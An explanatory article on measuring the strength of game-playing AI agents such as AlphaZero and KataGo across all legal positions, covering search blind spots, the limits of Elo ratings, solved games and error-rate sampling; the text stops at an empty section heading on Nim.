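# How to evaluate the strength of game-playing AI agents across all legal positions

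## What is a legal position, and how do game-playing agents choose a move?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo won four out of five Go games against the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Many of the strongest programs since then have learned by reinforcement learning, starting from random moves and improving by playing against themselves.

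People usually rate game-playing programs by the games they win. But a single game passes through a few hundred positions at most, and the rules allow far more positions than anyone could list. A program can win nearly all its games and still play badly from positions those games never reached. This has happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that lose to human amateurs but win most of their games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Evaluating an agent across all legal positions means measuring how well it plays from any position the rules allow, including those that sensible opponents would never steer towards.

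### Positions and their values

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The players take turns, both see the whole board, and there is no randomness. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) writes the rules of such a game as a function that takes a position and a move and returns exactly one next position. Every position either ends the game in a win, loss or draw, or gives the player to move a finite list of legal moves. A legal position is any position that can be reached from the starting position through legal moves, even bad ones.

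Each legal position has a game value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from it. We can find this value by working backwards from the end of the game. Suppose Black is to move in position P and can move to position Q or position R. In Q, White has one move that wins the game and one that loses it. White would pick the winning move, so the value of Q is a win for White. In R, White's only move ends the game in a draw, so the value of R is a draw. Black does better with the draw, so the value of P is also a draw.

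The same calculation works for a tree of any size. If +1 stands for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the side of the player to move, then

value(s) = the largest of −value(s′), over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach from s.

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent. An error is a move that worsens the game value for the player who makes it. Black's move from P to Q is an error because it turns a draw into a loss. But if White overlooks the winning reply, Black wins the game, and the error can't be seen from the result.

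For a small game, a computer can carry out the whole calculation. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. Researchers have also solved some larger games. For Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, a short formula replaces searching the tree. Chess and full-size Go are far too large for this method.

### The rules of Go

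Much of the evidence about weak spots in strong agents comes from Go, and understanding it requires knowing the rules. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. Some rule sets forbid suicide, a move that captures nothing and leaves the player's own group without liberties. Others allow it and remove the group.

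A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it as long as its owner answers correctly. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played in either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other is open. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

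A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring method that most programs use, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also receives komi, a fixed bonus for moving second that is typically 7.5 points.

Before counting, human players agree on which groups are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set popular in computer Go, can omit this step, in which case every stone left on the board counts as alive. A player who passes while dead enemy stones remain inside their territory then loses the points around those stones. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo under a version of these rules with automatic scoring, which was one of the rule sets it had trained on.

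### Why the board alone may not fix the position

Go also forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the board. Without this rule, two players could capture and recapture the same pair of stones forever. The rule complicates listing positions, because a move can be legal in one game and illegal in another with the same stones on the board, depending on the earlier moves. The game value can differ too. The inputs to KataGo's network therefore include the last five moves and the points where the repetition rule forbids a stone, as well as the current board (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

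In chess, too, the legal moves depend on more than where the pieces stand. A king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle (a joint move of king and rook), even though the board looks the same as if it had never moved. A pawn capture called en passant is legal only on the move right after the enemy pawn advances two squares. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess Position* page therefore lists the player to move, the castling rights and a possible en passant target alongside the pieces, and notes that detecting a threefold repetition also requires the record of earlier moves.

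### How many legal positions there are

Each of the 361 points of a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every group in it has at least one liberty. A 2 by 2 board has only 81 arrangements, so they are easy to check. Sixteen are illegal because they have no empty point, and eight more are illegal because a single stone sits between two enemy stones with no liberty. The other 57 are legal.

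In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of legal arrangements on the full board, about 2.08 × 10^170. Their program sweeps across the board and stores only the colours at the edge of the part it has covered and which stones there still need a liberty, so it doesn't have to go through the arrangements one by one. They also showed that play can reach every arrangement from the empty board, if necessary with one player passing repeatedly, so the count includes many boards that no serious game would produce. The count leaves out whose turn it is and the history of the game, so the number of positions in the full sense is larger still.

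Nobody knows exactly how many legal chess positions there are. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) estimates the number by sampling. Tromp first constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions that contains every legal one, then drew 2 million of them at random. For each, he and his helpers produced either a game that leads to the position or a proof that no game can. About 5.5% were legal, which gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error of around half a percent at 95% confidence. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10^28 years.

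### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

No program can search the whole tree, so every program leaves something out. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, game programmers from the 1950s onward aimed to look as far ahead as possible and try every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples continuations and deliberately misses some. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combined this kind of search with a neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

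The agent works with two estimates. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, called its prior, before any search takes place. The value network estimates who will win from the position, here on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. (In practice these are two outputs of one network, but it is convenient to speak of two.)

Tree search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts at the current position and moves down the tree, picking a move at each step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, estimates its value with the value network, and updates the average value of every move along the path. Each pass down the tree counts as one visit. Papers also use the terms playouts, simulations or nodes, with small technical differences. When the search reaches its visit limit, the agent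 normally plays the move with the most visits. An agent "without search" chooses its move directly from the policy network.

The training data come from self-play. The agent plays both sides of a game, using tree search for every move, and stores the positions. Training then adjusts the policy network so that its priors come closer to the shares of visits that the search gave each move, and adjusts the value network so that its estimate comes closer to the final result. In symbols, Silver and colleagues minimise

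(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v the value estimate, π(a) the share of visits for move a, and p(a) its prior. The improved networks guide the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so most outside tests use open-source programs built on the same method. KataGo, David Wu's Go program, reached superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess. Zhou and Riis (2022) use it in *Impartial Games* to study positions in which AlphaZero-style agents miss the winning move.

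### Why search can miss a move entirely

How the walk picks a move at each step matters a great deal for what follows. In KataGo, as Wu gives the rule, the search takes the move with the highest score, where

score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n).

V is the average value the search has found below the move so far, P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows slowly while the move is not visited and shrinks when it is. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so a move with a prior near zero gets almost none.

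Take a position with only two moves. An ordinary move has an average value that stays at 0.10, and the other move wins by force but has a low prior. The search has not visited the winning move yet, so there is no average to put in for V. KataGo assumes a value somewhat below that of the position as a whole, by 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already visited. Here that makes about −0.10. The winning move gets its first visit only when its bonus makes up this gap of 0.2 and also matches the ordinary move's own bonus. Solving for N gives these figures:

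| Prior of the winning move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | about 500 |
| 0.001 | about 35,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 3.3 million |

Wu ran KataGo's test matches at 1,600 visits per move. In that many visits, the search would try the first two moves in the table but not the last two. It would eventually try every move in the table if visits were unlimited, because √N keeps growing.

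Real cases can be worse. If the overlooked move is a reply some turns ahead, only a fraction of the visits reach the position where it matters, so a prior of 0.01 may already be too low. Even one visit to the move may not be enough, because if the value network's first estimate of the new position is too low, the search goes back to other moves. A blind spot is a position where the agent gives the correct move so low a prior that the search fails to find it. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows one in which KataGo, with 50 visits, misses a move that kills a large white group. The move's prior was too low, though amateur players can see that the move is right.

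Self-play does not automatically fix this. The policy network is trained to match each move's share of the search's visits, so if the search never visits a move, training pushes that move's prior even lower. To counter this, Wu made KataGo mix random noise into the priors at the start of each self-play search, with a weight of one quarter, and force extra visits to moves that the noise has brought in. In 5% of games, KataGo also branches off early with a move picked from a handful of random candidates, so that some of the training data come from very unusual openings. These measures widen the range of positions, but the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues tested had still learned from only about 2.9 billion stored positions. Even if all of them were different, they would make up less than one in 10^160 of the legal arrangements on a 19 by 19 board, and the network has to generalise to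 the rest from what it has seen.

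## What do match results and Elo ratings measure?

A match result records how often one agent beat another under particular conditions. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, condenses many such results into one rating per player. That rating describes how an agent did in the games it played, against the opponents it met.

### From results to a rating

The system turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

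E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A has 1,600 points and B has 1,400. The exponent is −0.5, and E_A comes to 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. After each game the system corrects A's rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

S_A is A's actual score in the game, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. If K is 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Zhou and Riis, who rated agents that had learned Nim, used a K of 32 for an agent's first 20 games and 16 after that.

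*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings stop drifting when each player's total expected score equals its total actual score. A rating is therefore a kind of average, and players with very different records can have the same rating. For example, a player who always beats half the pool and always loses to the other half can have the same rating as one who breaks even with everyone.

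Chance also makes Elo estimates imprecise. KataGo won 246 games in one 400-game match against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source rebuild of AlphaZero for Go. That score implies a lead of 81 Elo points, but Wu gives a margin of error of 36 points either way.

### Opponents, thinking time and colour

Only differences between ratings enter the Elo formula, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players used to calculate it. This matters a great deal for self-play Elo, where developers rate each new network by its games against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, replaced its best network whenever a new one scored at least 55% against it over 400 games. A 55% score corresponds to a 35-point Elo advantage. A hundred such replacements would add about 3,500 points, and the formula would then predict that the first network should beat the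 last about once in 500 million games. But the first and last networks never play each other in this procedure, and a network can learn to beat its predecessor without getting much better against other opponents.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe self-play Elo as "inflated" for this reason. They also found that comparing networks at closer intervals during training raised the ratings further. They rated the same networks by Nash averaging, a method from Balduzzi and colleagues that scores each agent against the strongest mixture of agents in the pool. Those ratings showed a drop in skill between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in self-play Elo.

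The inflation can be large. In the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a user asks how Leela Zero, a volunteer Go program, could have 15,000 points when AlphaGo Zero stopped at about 5,000. Another user replies that Leela Zero's rating came from self-play, while DeepMind had tied AlphaGo Zero's to published ratings of other programs. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that tests against a fixed set of other opponents confirmed that Leela Zero was getting stronger, but did not confirm the size of the improvement.

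Outside opponents make a rating more informative, but the rating still depends on which opponents are used. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged agents moved significantly when the researchers changed which other agents took part, so they relied mainly on win rates against a named opponent.

An agent's rating also depends on how much search it uses. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional, and that 512 visits per move add about 1,762 Elo points. That would put KataGo with that much search at about 4,500 on a scale of human Go ratings, over 600 points above the best human. They calculated this figure by adding a difference measured among KataGo networks to a rating measured on the human scale. This works only if Elo differences carry over from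 one pool of players to another, which they say they are assuming.

More time per move, or faster hardware in the same time, allows more visits. How much the extra visits help can depend on colour. When Tian and colleagues gave one of two identical agents twice as much search, it won 80 to 90% of its games as White but only 55 to 75% as Black.

### AlphaZero's matches of 2017

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in three 100-game matches, with one minute per move. It played champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, it played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

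| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days) | 60 | – | 40 | 70 |

In chess, AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games as White against Stockfish and only 3 of its 50 as Black. Silver and colleagues also ran a 100-game match from each of the 12 openings most popular with human players, and AlphaZero won every match.

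According to the chess site chess24, critics of the match conditions said that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores, and that a fixed minute per move kept it from managing its own time. DeepMind (2018) answered with a match of 1,000 games, in which each player had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It was still clearly stronger, but this score implies a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its 2017 lead.

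The six losses are 0.6% of the games. An agent that loses at that rate has a 55% chance of playing 100 games without a loss, so the lack of losses in 2017 was not good evidence that Stockfish could not beat AlphaZero.

The opening moves also affected the results. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that Stockfish, when given an opening book (a store of prepared first moves), won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black, though AlphaZero still won the match.

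These matches tested only a tiny sample of the legal positions in chess and Go, because the games began from the normal starting position or from openings common in human and tournament play. The opponents were built to play well in general, not to find AlphaZero's particular errors. The Go match was the narrowest test, because its only opponent had learned by nearly the same method. If that method leaves a weakness, both players may have it, and then neither will exploit it.

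### A weakness the rating hardly registers

An agent can win every game against strong opponents and still have a known weakness. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Yet Tian and colleagues report that their program never fully mastered ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn to read early. On a set of 100 ladder positions, the later version still made mistakes near the end of training, even with 6,400 visits per move. In some of the games against professionals, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly, in part because of ladders. The professionals could not keep the advantage, so the match score does not reflect these drops.

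A rarer weakness leaves even less of a trace. Take two equal players in a game without draws, and suppose that a blind spot makes player A lose one game in 10,000 that it would otherwise have won. A's expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.4999. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

400 × log₁₀(0.4999 / 0.5001) ≈ −0.07.

The blind spot lowers A's Elo rating by 0.07 points. The chance that it never appears in a 1,000-game match is about 90% (0.9999^1000). If it does appear, it will probably account for one loss among about 500, indistinguishable in the score from the others. Telling a drop this small from luck would take around 100 million games, because the random error in a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of games.

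If an opponent knows how to steer the game into the position every time, A loses every game to that opponent. The figure of one in 10,000 measured only how often ordinary opponents reached the position by accident, not how hard it is to reach on purpose.

Adding the new opponent to the rating pool would barely help. If A plays the new opponent and each of 1,000 players of its own strength equally often, the extra losses lower its rating by less than one Elo point.

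### Cycles

The opponent that beats A may be weak against everyone else. For example, the programs Wang and colleagues trained lose to human amateurs, the amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the programs. Giving each player a single rating can't represent this cycle, which is like rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo would have to be rated above the amateurs, the amateurs above the programs, and the programs above KataGo.

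Elo assumes that odds multiply, which is a stronger assumption than the absence of cycles. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the formula requires A to beat C at 6 to 1. When the odds don't multiply, some of Elo's predictions must be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

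Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, another with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The percentages below are for the program named first.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
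| Value-network version v policy-network version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network version v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v value-network version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues propose giving each player two more numbers to capture the cyclic part of the results, as shown in the last column. This improves the predictions a lot, but players no longer fall into a simple order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which develops another method of this kind, acknowledges that such scores can be harder to interpret than a single rating.

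Cycles also make it easy to distort a ranking. Adding a second copy of scissors to a pool of rock, paper and scissors moves rock into first place, although each strategy plays as it did before. Rock now wins two of its three pairings, while paper wins only one. Nash averaging avoids this problem because extra copies of an agent don't affect it, but it can't account for opponents that aren't yet in the pool.

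Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player places stones only on its own half of the board, and the order of the stones encodes an identification number. Once both players have read each other's number, they consult a fixed list of who beats whom, and the listed loser loses on purpose. The list can contain any set of results, including a cycle of this length.

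No sensible player would use such strategies, so Czarnecki and colleagues also studied more ordinary ones. They sampled about 1,000 agents, mostly tree-search programs of varying strength, for each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 by 3 board. Cycles were most common among agents of middling strength and became rarer towards the strongest and weakest, which is the spinning-top shape in the paper's title. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in human games from two online chess servers.

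This is only limited evidence that cycles hardly matter for the best agents, because nobody had trained the sampled agents to beat one particular opponent. The tip of the spinning top also stands for perfect play, and a program can be far stronger than every human and still be some way below that, as the cycle through KataGo shows.

### A test set of 1,000 Go positions

Another way to measure strength is to test an agent's moves in a fixed set of positions instead of having it play games. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, built such a test, KataGo-Bench-1K, while training a language model to play Go. Its 1,000 positions were sampled across players of many skill levels. KataGo analysed each position and listed candidate moves, and an answer counts as correct if it is on the list. A program that imitates beginners scored 67.4%, and one that imitates top amateurs and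 professionals scored 87.8%.

Ma and colleagues checked the test by running a tournament among several models and comparing their Elo ratings with their test scores. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line. The models differed widely in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the result is still good evidence that the test ranks agents much as ordinary games do.

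It is not evidence about rare positions, because the two measures sample the same kind of play. If a blind spot affects one in 10,000 of the positions that come up in normal games, a test of 1,000 such positions again has about a 90% chance of including none of the affected ones. If the test did include one, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

Adding more positions would reduce this problem, but the test still couldn't reveal KataGo's own errors, because KataGo supplies the answers. Where KataGo misjudges a position, its list may leave out the correct move, and an agent that finds that move loses a mark.

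## What would it mean to play well from every legal position?

An agent plays well from every legal position if it never makes an error, wherever the game starts. Research on solving games already uses a standard this strict. Solving a game means working out the result when both sides play perfectly. Researchers distinguish three grades of solution, which differ in how many positions they cover.

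### Three grades of solved game

An ultra-weak solution gives the game value of the starting position, but not necessarily a way to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then use that strategy to win. If the strategy calls for the hexagon already taken, the first player can play on any empty one. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one. The argument works on a board of any size, but it doesn't identify a winning move.

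A weak solution adds a strategy that guarantees this value from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw, and built a program that never loses from the starting position. The program looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then searches to the end of the game. The proof leaves out nearly all of Othello's roughly 10^28 positions.

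A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every legal position. Connect Four has one. Its players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6 GB table of wins and draws for the whole game, which took 47 hours and 128 GB of memory to compute.

The difference between a weak and a strong solution shows up when the opponent makes a mistake. In a game that is a draw with perfect play, a strategy that guarantees the draw is a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after an opponent's error, as Takizawa (2024) points out in *Semi-Strongly Solved*. A strong solution would include the winning move.

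### Champions and experts

The distinction between weak and strong solutions also applies to how learned agents play, although these agents don't come with proofs. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, as a weak solution does. They call it an expert if it plays a best move from every legal position, as a strong solution does. A champion can play badly in positions it is able to avoid, and they compare it to a fighter who is useless in the jungle but can always force the fight to take place in the savanna.

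Another example is a Nim position with one heap of 2 counters and N heaps of 1. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

If N = 100, the first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2. This leaves 100 heaps of 1, and each later turn removes one heap, so all later moves are equally good. The opponent takes the first heap, and the first player takes the hundredth and wins. If N is odd, the winning move is to take only one counter from the heap of 2, which also leaves an even number of heaps of 1. In both cases, only one opening move wins, and the first player needs to know only that move to win.

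With N = 100, an agent that takes the whole heap of 2 whenever that heap is present is a champion. It wins every game in which it moves first, and no strategy can guarantee a win when moving second, because the starting position is then lost against perfect play.

But the agent is far from an expert. While the heap of 2 is untouched, the heaps of 1 can be present or gone in 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The correct move depends on whether the number of heaps of 1 is even or odd, which neural networks are bad at learning. The agent is wrong in every odd case. Suppose it moves second and the opponent begins by taking a heap of 1. This is an error, because the agent could now win by taking one counter from the heap of 2, but it takes both counters and loses.

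Zhou and Riis find it plausible that in some games an agent can't be a champion without also being an expert, because the winning side can't stop the opponent from steering the game into unfamiliar positions, but they don't prove this.

### Which positions a champion must get right

It helps to give names to three sets of positions:

- **Legal positions** are all those that the rules allow.
- **Opponent-reachable positions** are those that can arise when the agent follows its own strategy from the start and the opponent may play any legal move.
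- **Ordinary positions** are those seen in games between players who are simply trying to play well.

A champion needs correct play only in opponent-reachable positions. If we replaced its moves in all other positions with the worst ones available, it would still be a champion, because those positions never come up in games it plays from the start. It can even make some errors in opponent-reachable positions, as long as it never drops below the value of the starting position.

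Takizawa counted the Connect Four positions that can arise when one player always plays a best move, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and the other plays any legal move. The count includes games where the perfect player moves first and those where it moves second.

| Discs on the board | Legal positions | Reachable against a perfect player | Legal positions for each reachable one |
|---|---|---|---|
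| 6 | 16,422 | 477 | 34 |
| 12 | 12,236,101 | 25,741 | 475 |
| 24 | 60,830,813,459 | 6,816,505 | about 8,900 |
| Any number | 4,531,985,219,092 | 342,134,570 | about 13,200 |

The reachable set is so much smaller because only one player has a choice. If every turn offers b moves and a game lasts d turns, there are b^d possible games, but only about b^(d/2) once one player's replies are fixed. The number of positions shrinks less than the number of games, because many different games lead to the same position. Takizawa found 342 million positions, well above the square root of 4.5 trillion, which is about 2 million.

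The set of opponent-reachable positions depends on the agent. Takizawa notes that a different rule for choosing between equally good moves can change the set. Similarly, a Go agent that gets more visits per move will play some different moves and so face different positions. If its search involves chance, the set grows.

Nobody can list these positions for a Go agent, but game results can still show that it is not a champion. With a komi of 7.5 there are no draws, so one colour has a forced win from the empty board, though nobody knows which. An agent that loses one game as Black and another as White has therefore lost one of them from a winning position.

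### One agent, three error rates

If an agent isn't perfect, we can ask how often it makes errors. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) did this for human chess players in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They used positions with at most six pieces, because endgame tablebases (tables computed backwards from the end of the game) give the exact value of these positions and so show for certain which moves are errors. The positions came from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They left out lost positions, because a player who is already losing can't make the value worse.

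For an agent, let e(s) be the probability that it makes an error in position s, and D(s) the probability that the test draws position s. Then

error rate under D = Σ D(s) × e(s),

where the sum runs over all positions. An expert has an error rate of zero whatever D is. For other agents, the result depends on D. If an agent always plays the same move in the same position, and gets at least one position right and one wrong, some choice of D will give it any error rate from 0 to 100%.

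For example, the Nim agent that always takes the whole heap of 2 cannot make an error once that heap is gone, so we only need to test positions where the heap remains.

The starting position is the only one that counts, and in self-play the agent plays it correctly by taking the heap of 2.

Now suppose people play these games and, on a quarter of their turns, leave the heap of 2 alone and take a heap of 1 instead. 256 such games all start with 100 heaps of 1 and the heap of 2. On average, 64 of them reach 99 heaps of 1 with the heap of 2 intact, 16 reach 98, 4 reach 97, and 1 reaches 96. The agent is wrong when there are 99 or 97 heaps of 1, which is 68 of the 341 positions counted here.

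Finally, we could draw uniformly from all 2^100 combinations. Half of them have an odd number of heaps of 1.

| Where the test positions come from | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The agent's self-play | 0% |
| Games between people | 20% |
| All combinations, equally likely | 50% |

Real self-play is less narrow than this, because training usually adds some random moves. But it can still leave out the positions where an agent is weakest. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a different search method for training chess programs, gives an example from a self-play game. The network evaluates a position as good for White when it is good for Black. Ordinary search doesn't visit this position, so the network would not learn from it in ordinary self-play.

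Playing random moves doesn't give a uniform sample of legal positions either. Every Connect Four game passes through a position with six discs, since nobody can win before the seventh disc. A game has at most 43 positions, so at least one in 43 positions from random games has six discs, compared with one in 276 million among all legal positions.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested Connect Four agents on two sets of 1,500 positions. One set came from random play, and the other from a perfect solver playing itself with some random moves mixed in. Random games tend to end early, so the researchers balanced the positions by the number of moves played and the number remaining. The result has a good spread of easy and hard positions but is again not a uniform sample.

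An error rate counts all errors equally, so Boige and colleagues also measure regret, the average loss of value per move. By this measure, turning a win into a loss counts twice as much as turning it into a draw.

An error rate also ignores differences between moves that keep the same value. Two moves may both hold a draw, but one may be much harder for the opponent to answer. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) uses the term "ultra-strongly solved" for games with a known strategy that improves the chances of beating the game value against a fallible opponent. An agent doesn't need such a strategy to be an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense.

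Comparing error rates from different tests is risky, because some positions are much harder than others. In Anderson and colleagues' data, positions with exactly one bad move and positions with exactly one good move were both common. With 20 legal moves, a player who chooses at random errs 5% of the time when only one move is bad and 95% of the time when only one is good.

### What a sample without errors can prove

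Suppose we draw n positions at random and the agent makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. We can find the error rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. (If the agent makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.)

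For n = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, so 0.03% of them is about 1.4 × 10^41. An agent could get 10,000 random legal positions right and still make errors in more than 10^41 others.

Larger samples don't change this much. The random sample that Tromp used to count chess positions contained about 110,000 legal ones. An agent that played correctly in all of them could still make errors in about 10^40 positions. The sample was large enough to estimate the number of legal positions to within around half a percent because legal positions were common enough in it, but a sample of that size can easily miss rare errors.

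The 3/n limit also assumes the draws are independent. Taking 10,000 positions from 100 games violates this assumption, because an agent that misjudges a group of stones may keep misjudging it for fifty moves. We also need an oracle, a source of provably correct answers, which we don't have for most chess positions. The limit applies only to the distribution we sampled.

An error rate of 0.03% per move can matter even in ordinary play. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 moves per game will make an error in about 3% of its games.

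For Connect Four, we could test an agent on every position instead of a sample. If the agent chose a million moves per second, testing it on all 4.5 trillion positions would take about 52 days, with Böck's solution as the oracle for judging its moves.

### Do absurd positions matter?

Most legal chess positions look nothing like those in real games, and Tromp says the vast majority look weird (johntromp, *On the number of chess positions*, chess.com thread). Many contain promoted pawns, which have reached the far end of the board and become queens or other pieces. *Chess, Ludemes and Trees* (Cazenave, 2022) reports Daniel Gourion's result that there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements of the pieces without promotion. Even counted twice, once for each player to move, these arrangements make up less than one in six million legal positions.

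A uniform sample would therefore consist almost entirely of positions with promoted pieces. These positions also tend to have crowded boards. In a random sample of 100 candidate positions that johntromp describes, every position had between 26 and 29 of the original 32 pieces and pawns. In real games, pawns rarely promote while so many pieces and pawns remain.

This is a good reason not to judge an agent by a uniform sample alone. Few people care how a chess program handles a board full of queens, and its score there could be misleading. If one side is several queens ahead, for example, nearly every move may keep the win, so even a weak agent would make few errors. Boige and colleagues point out a similar problem in training, where a narrow range of positions may miss important ones, while a broad range may waste most of the training on irrelevant ones.

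The natural alternative is to give plausible positions more weight, but it is hard to say which positions are plausible. When another user in the thread wanted to count only "sensible" positions, johntromp replied that there is no sensible way to define them. Leaving out promotions doesn't work, because it excludes many positions from real games and most of those left still look weird.

We could instead weight positions by how often they occur in recorded games, but a position that has never occurred would then get no weight, however normal it looks. Lan and colleagues took positions from Go games and added two stones that made no real difference to the game. In 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tried, they found a position where adding the stones made KataGo, with 50 visits, play a losing move. These altered positions had probably never occurred before, but they were only two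 stones away from ones that had.

A more basic objection to weighting positions by frequency is that the opponent helps choose which positions arise. A position that was rare in past games, like the blind spot that lowered player A's Elo rating by only 0.07 points, may come up in every game once an opponent knows how to reach it. The average error rate is then a poor guide to the agent's results. Exploitability, which is how much the most damaging opponent can gain, is a more useful measure.

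If the agent plays whole games from the normal start, this objection is a reason to care about every position an opponent can reach against it, including strange ones. It doesn't show that every legal position matters, because an opponent makes only half the moves and can't fill a chessboard with promoted pieces from both sides unless the agent's own moves help.

Other uses, such as analysis, require more. Go players use KataGo to analyse their own games, where the positions come from the mistakes of two humans, not from KataGo's strategy. Takizawa similarly argues that a solution to a game can cover only the positions reachable against a perfect player if the program plays from the start, but that analysing arbitrary positions requires a strong solution.

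For chess and Go, even the opponent-reachable positions are too numerous to check, and playing random moves against the agent is a poor way to sample them. If a weakness appears only after the opponent plays ten exact moves, each from about 200 legal options, a random opponent would find it about once in 10^23 games.

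## What does checking positions one by one reveal in Nim?

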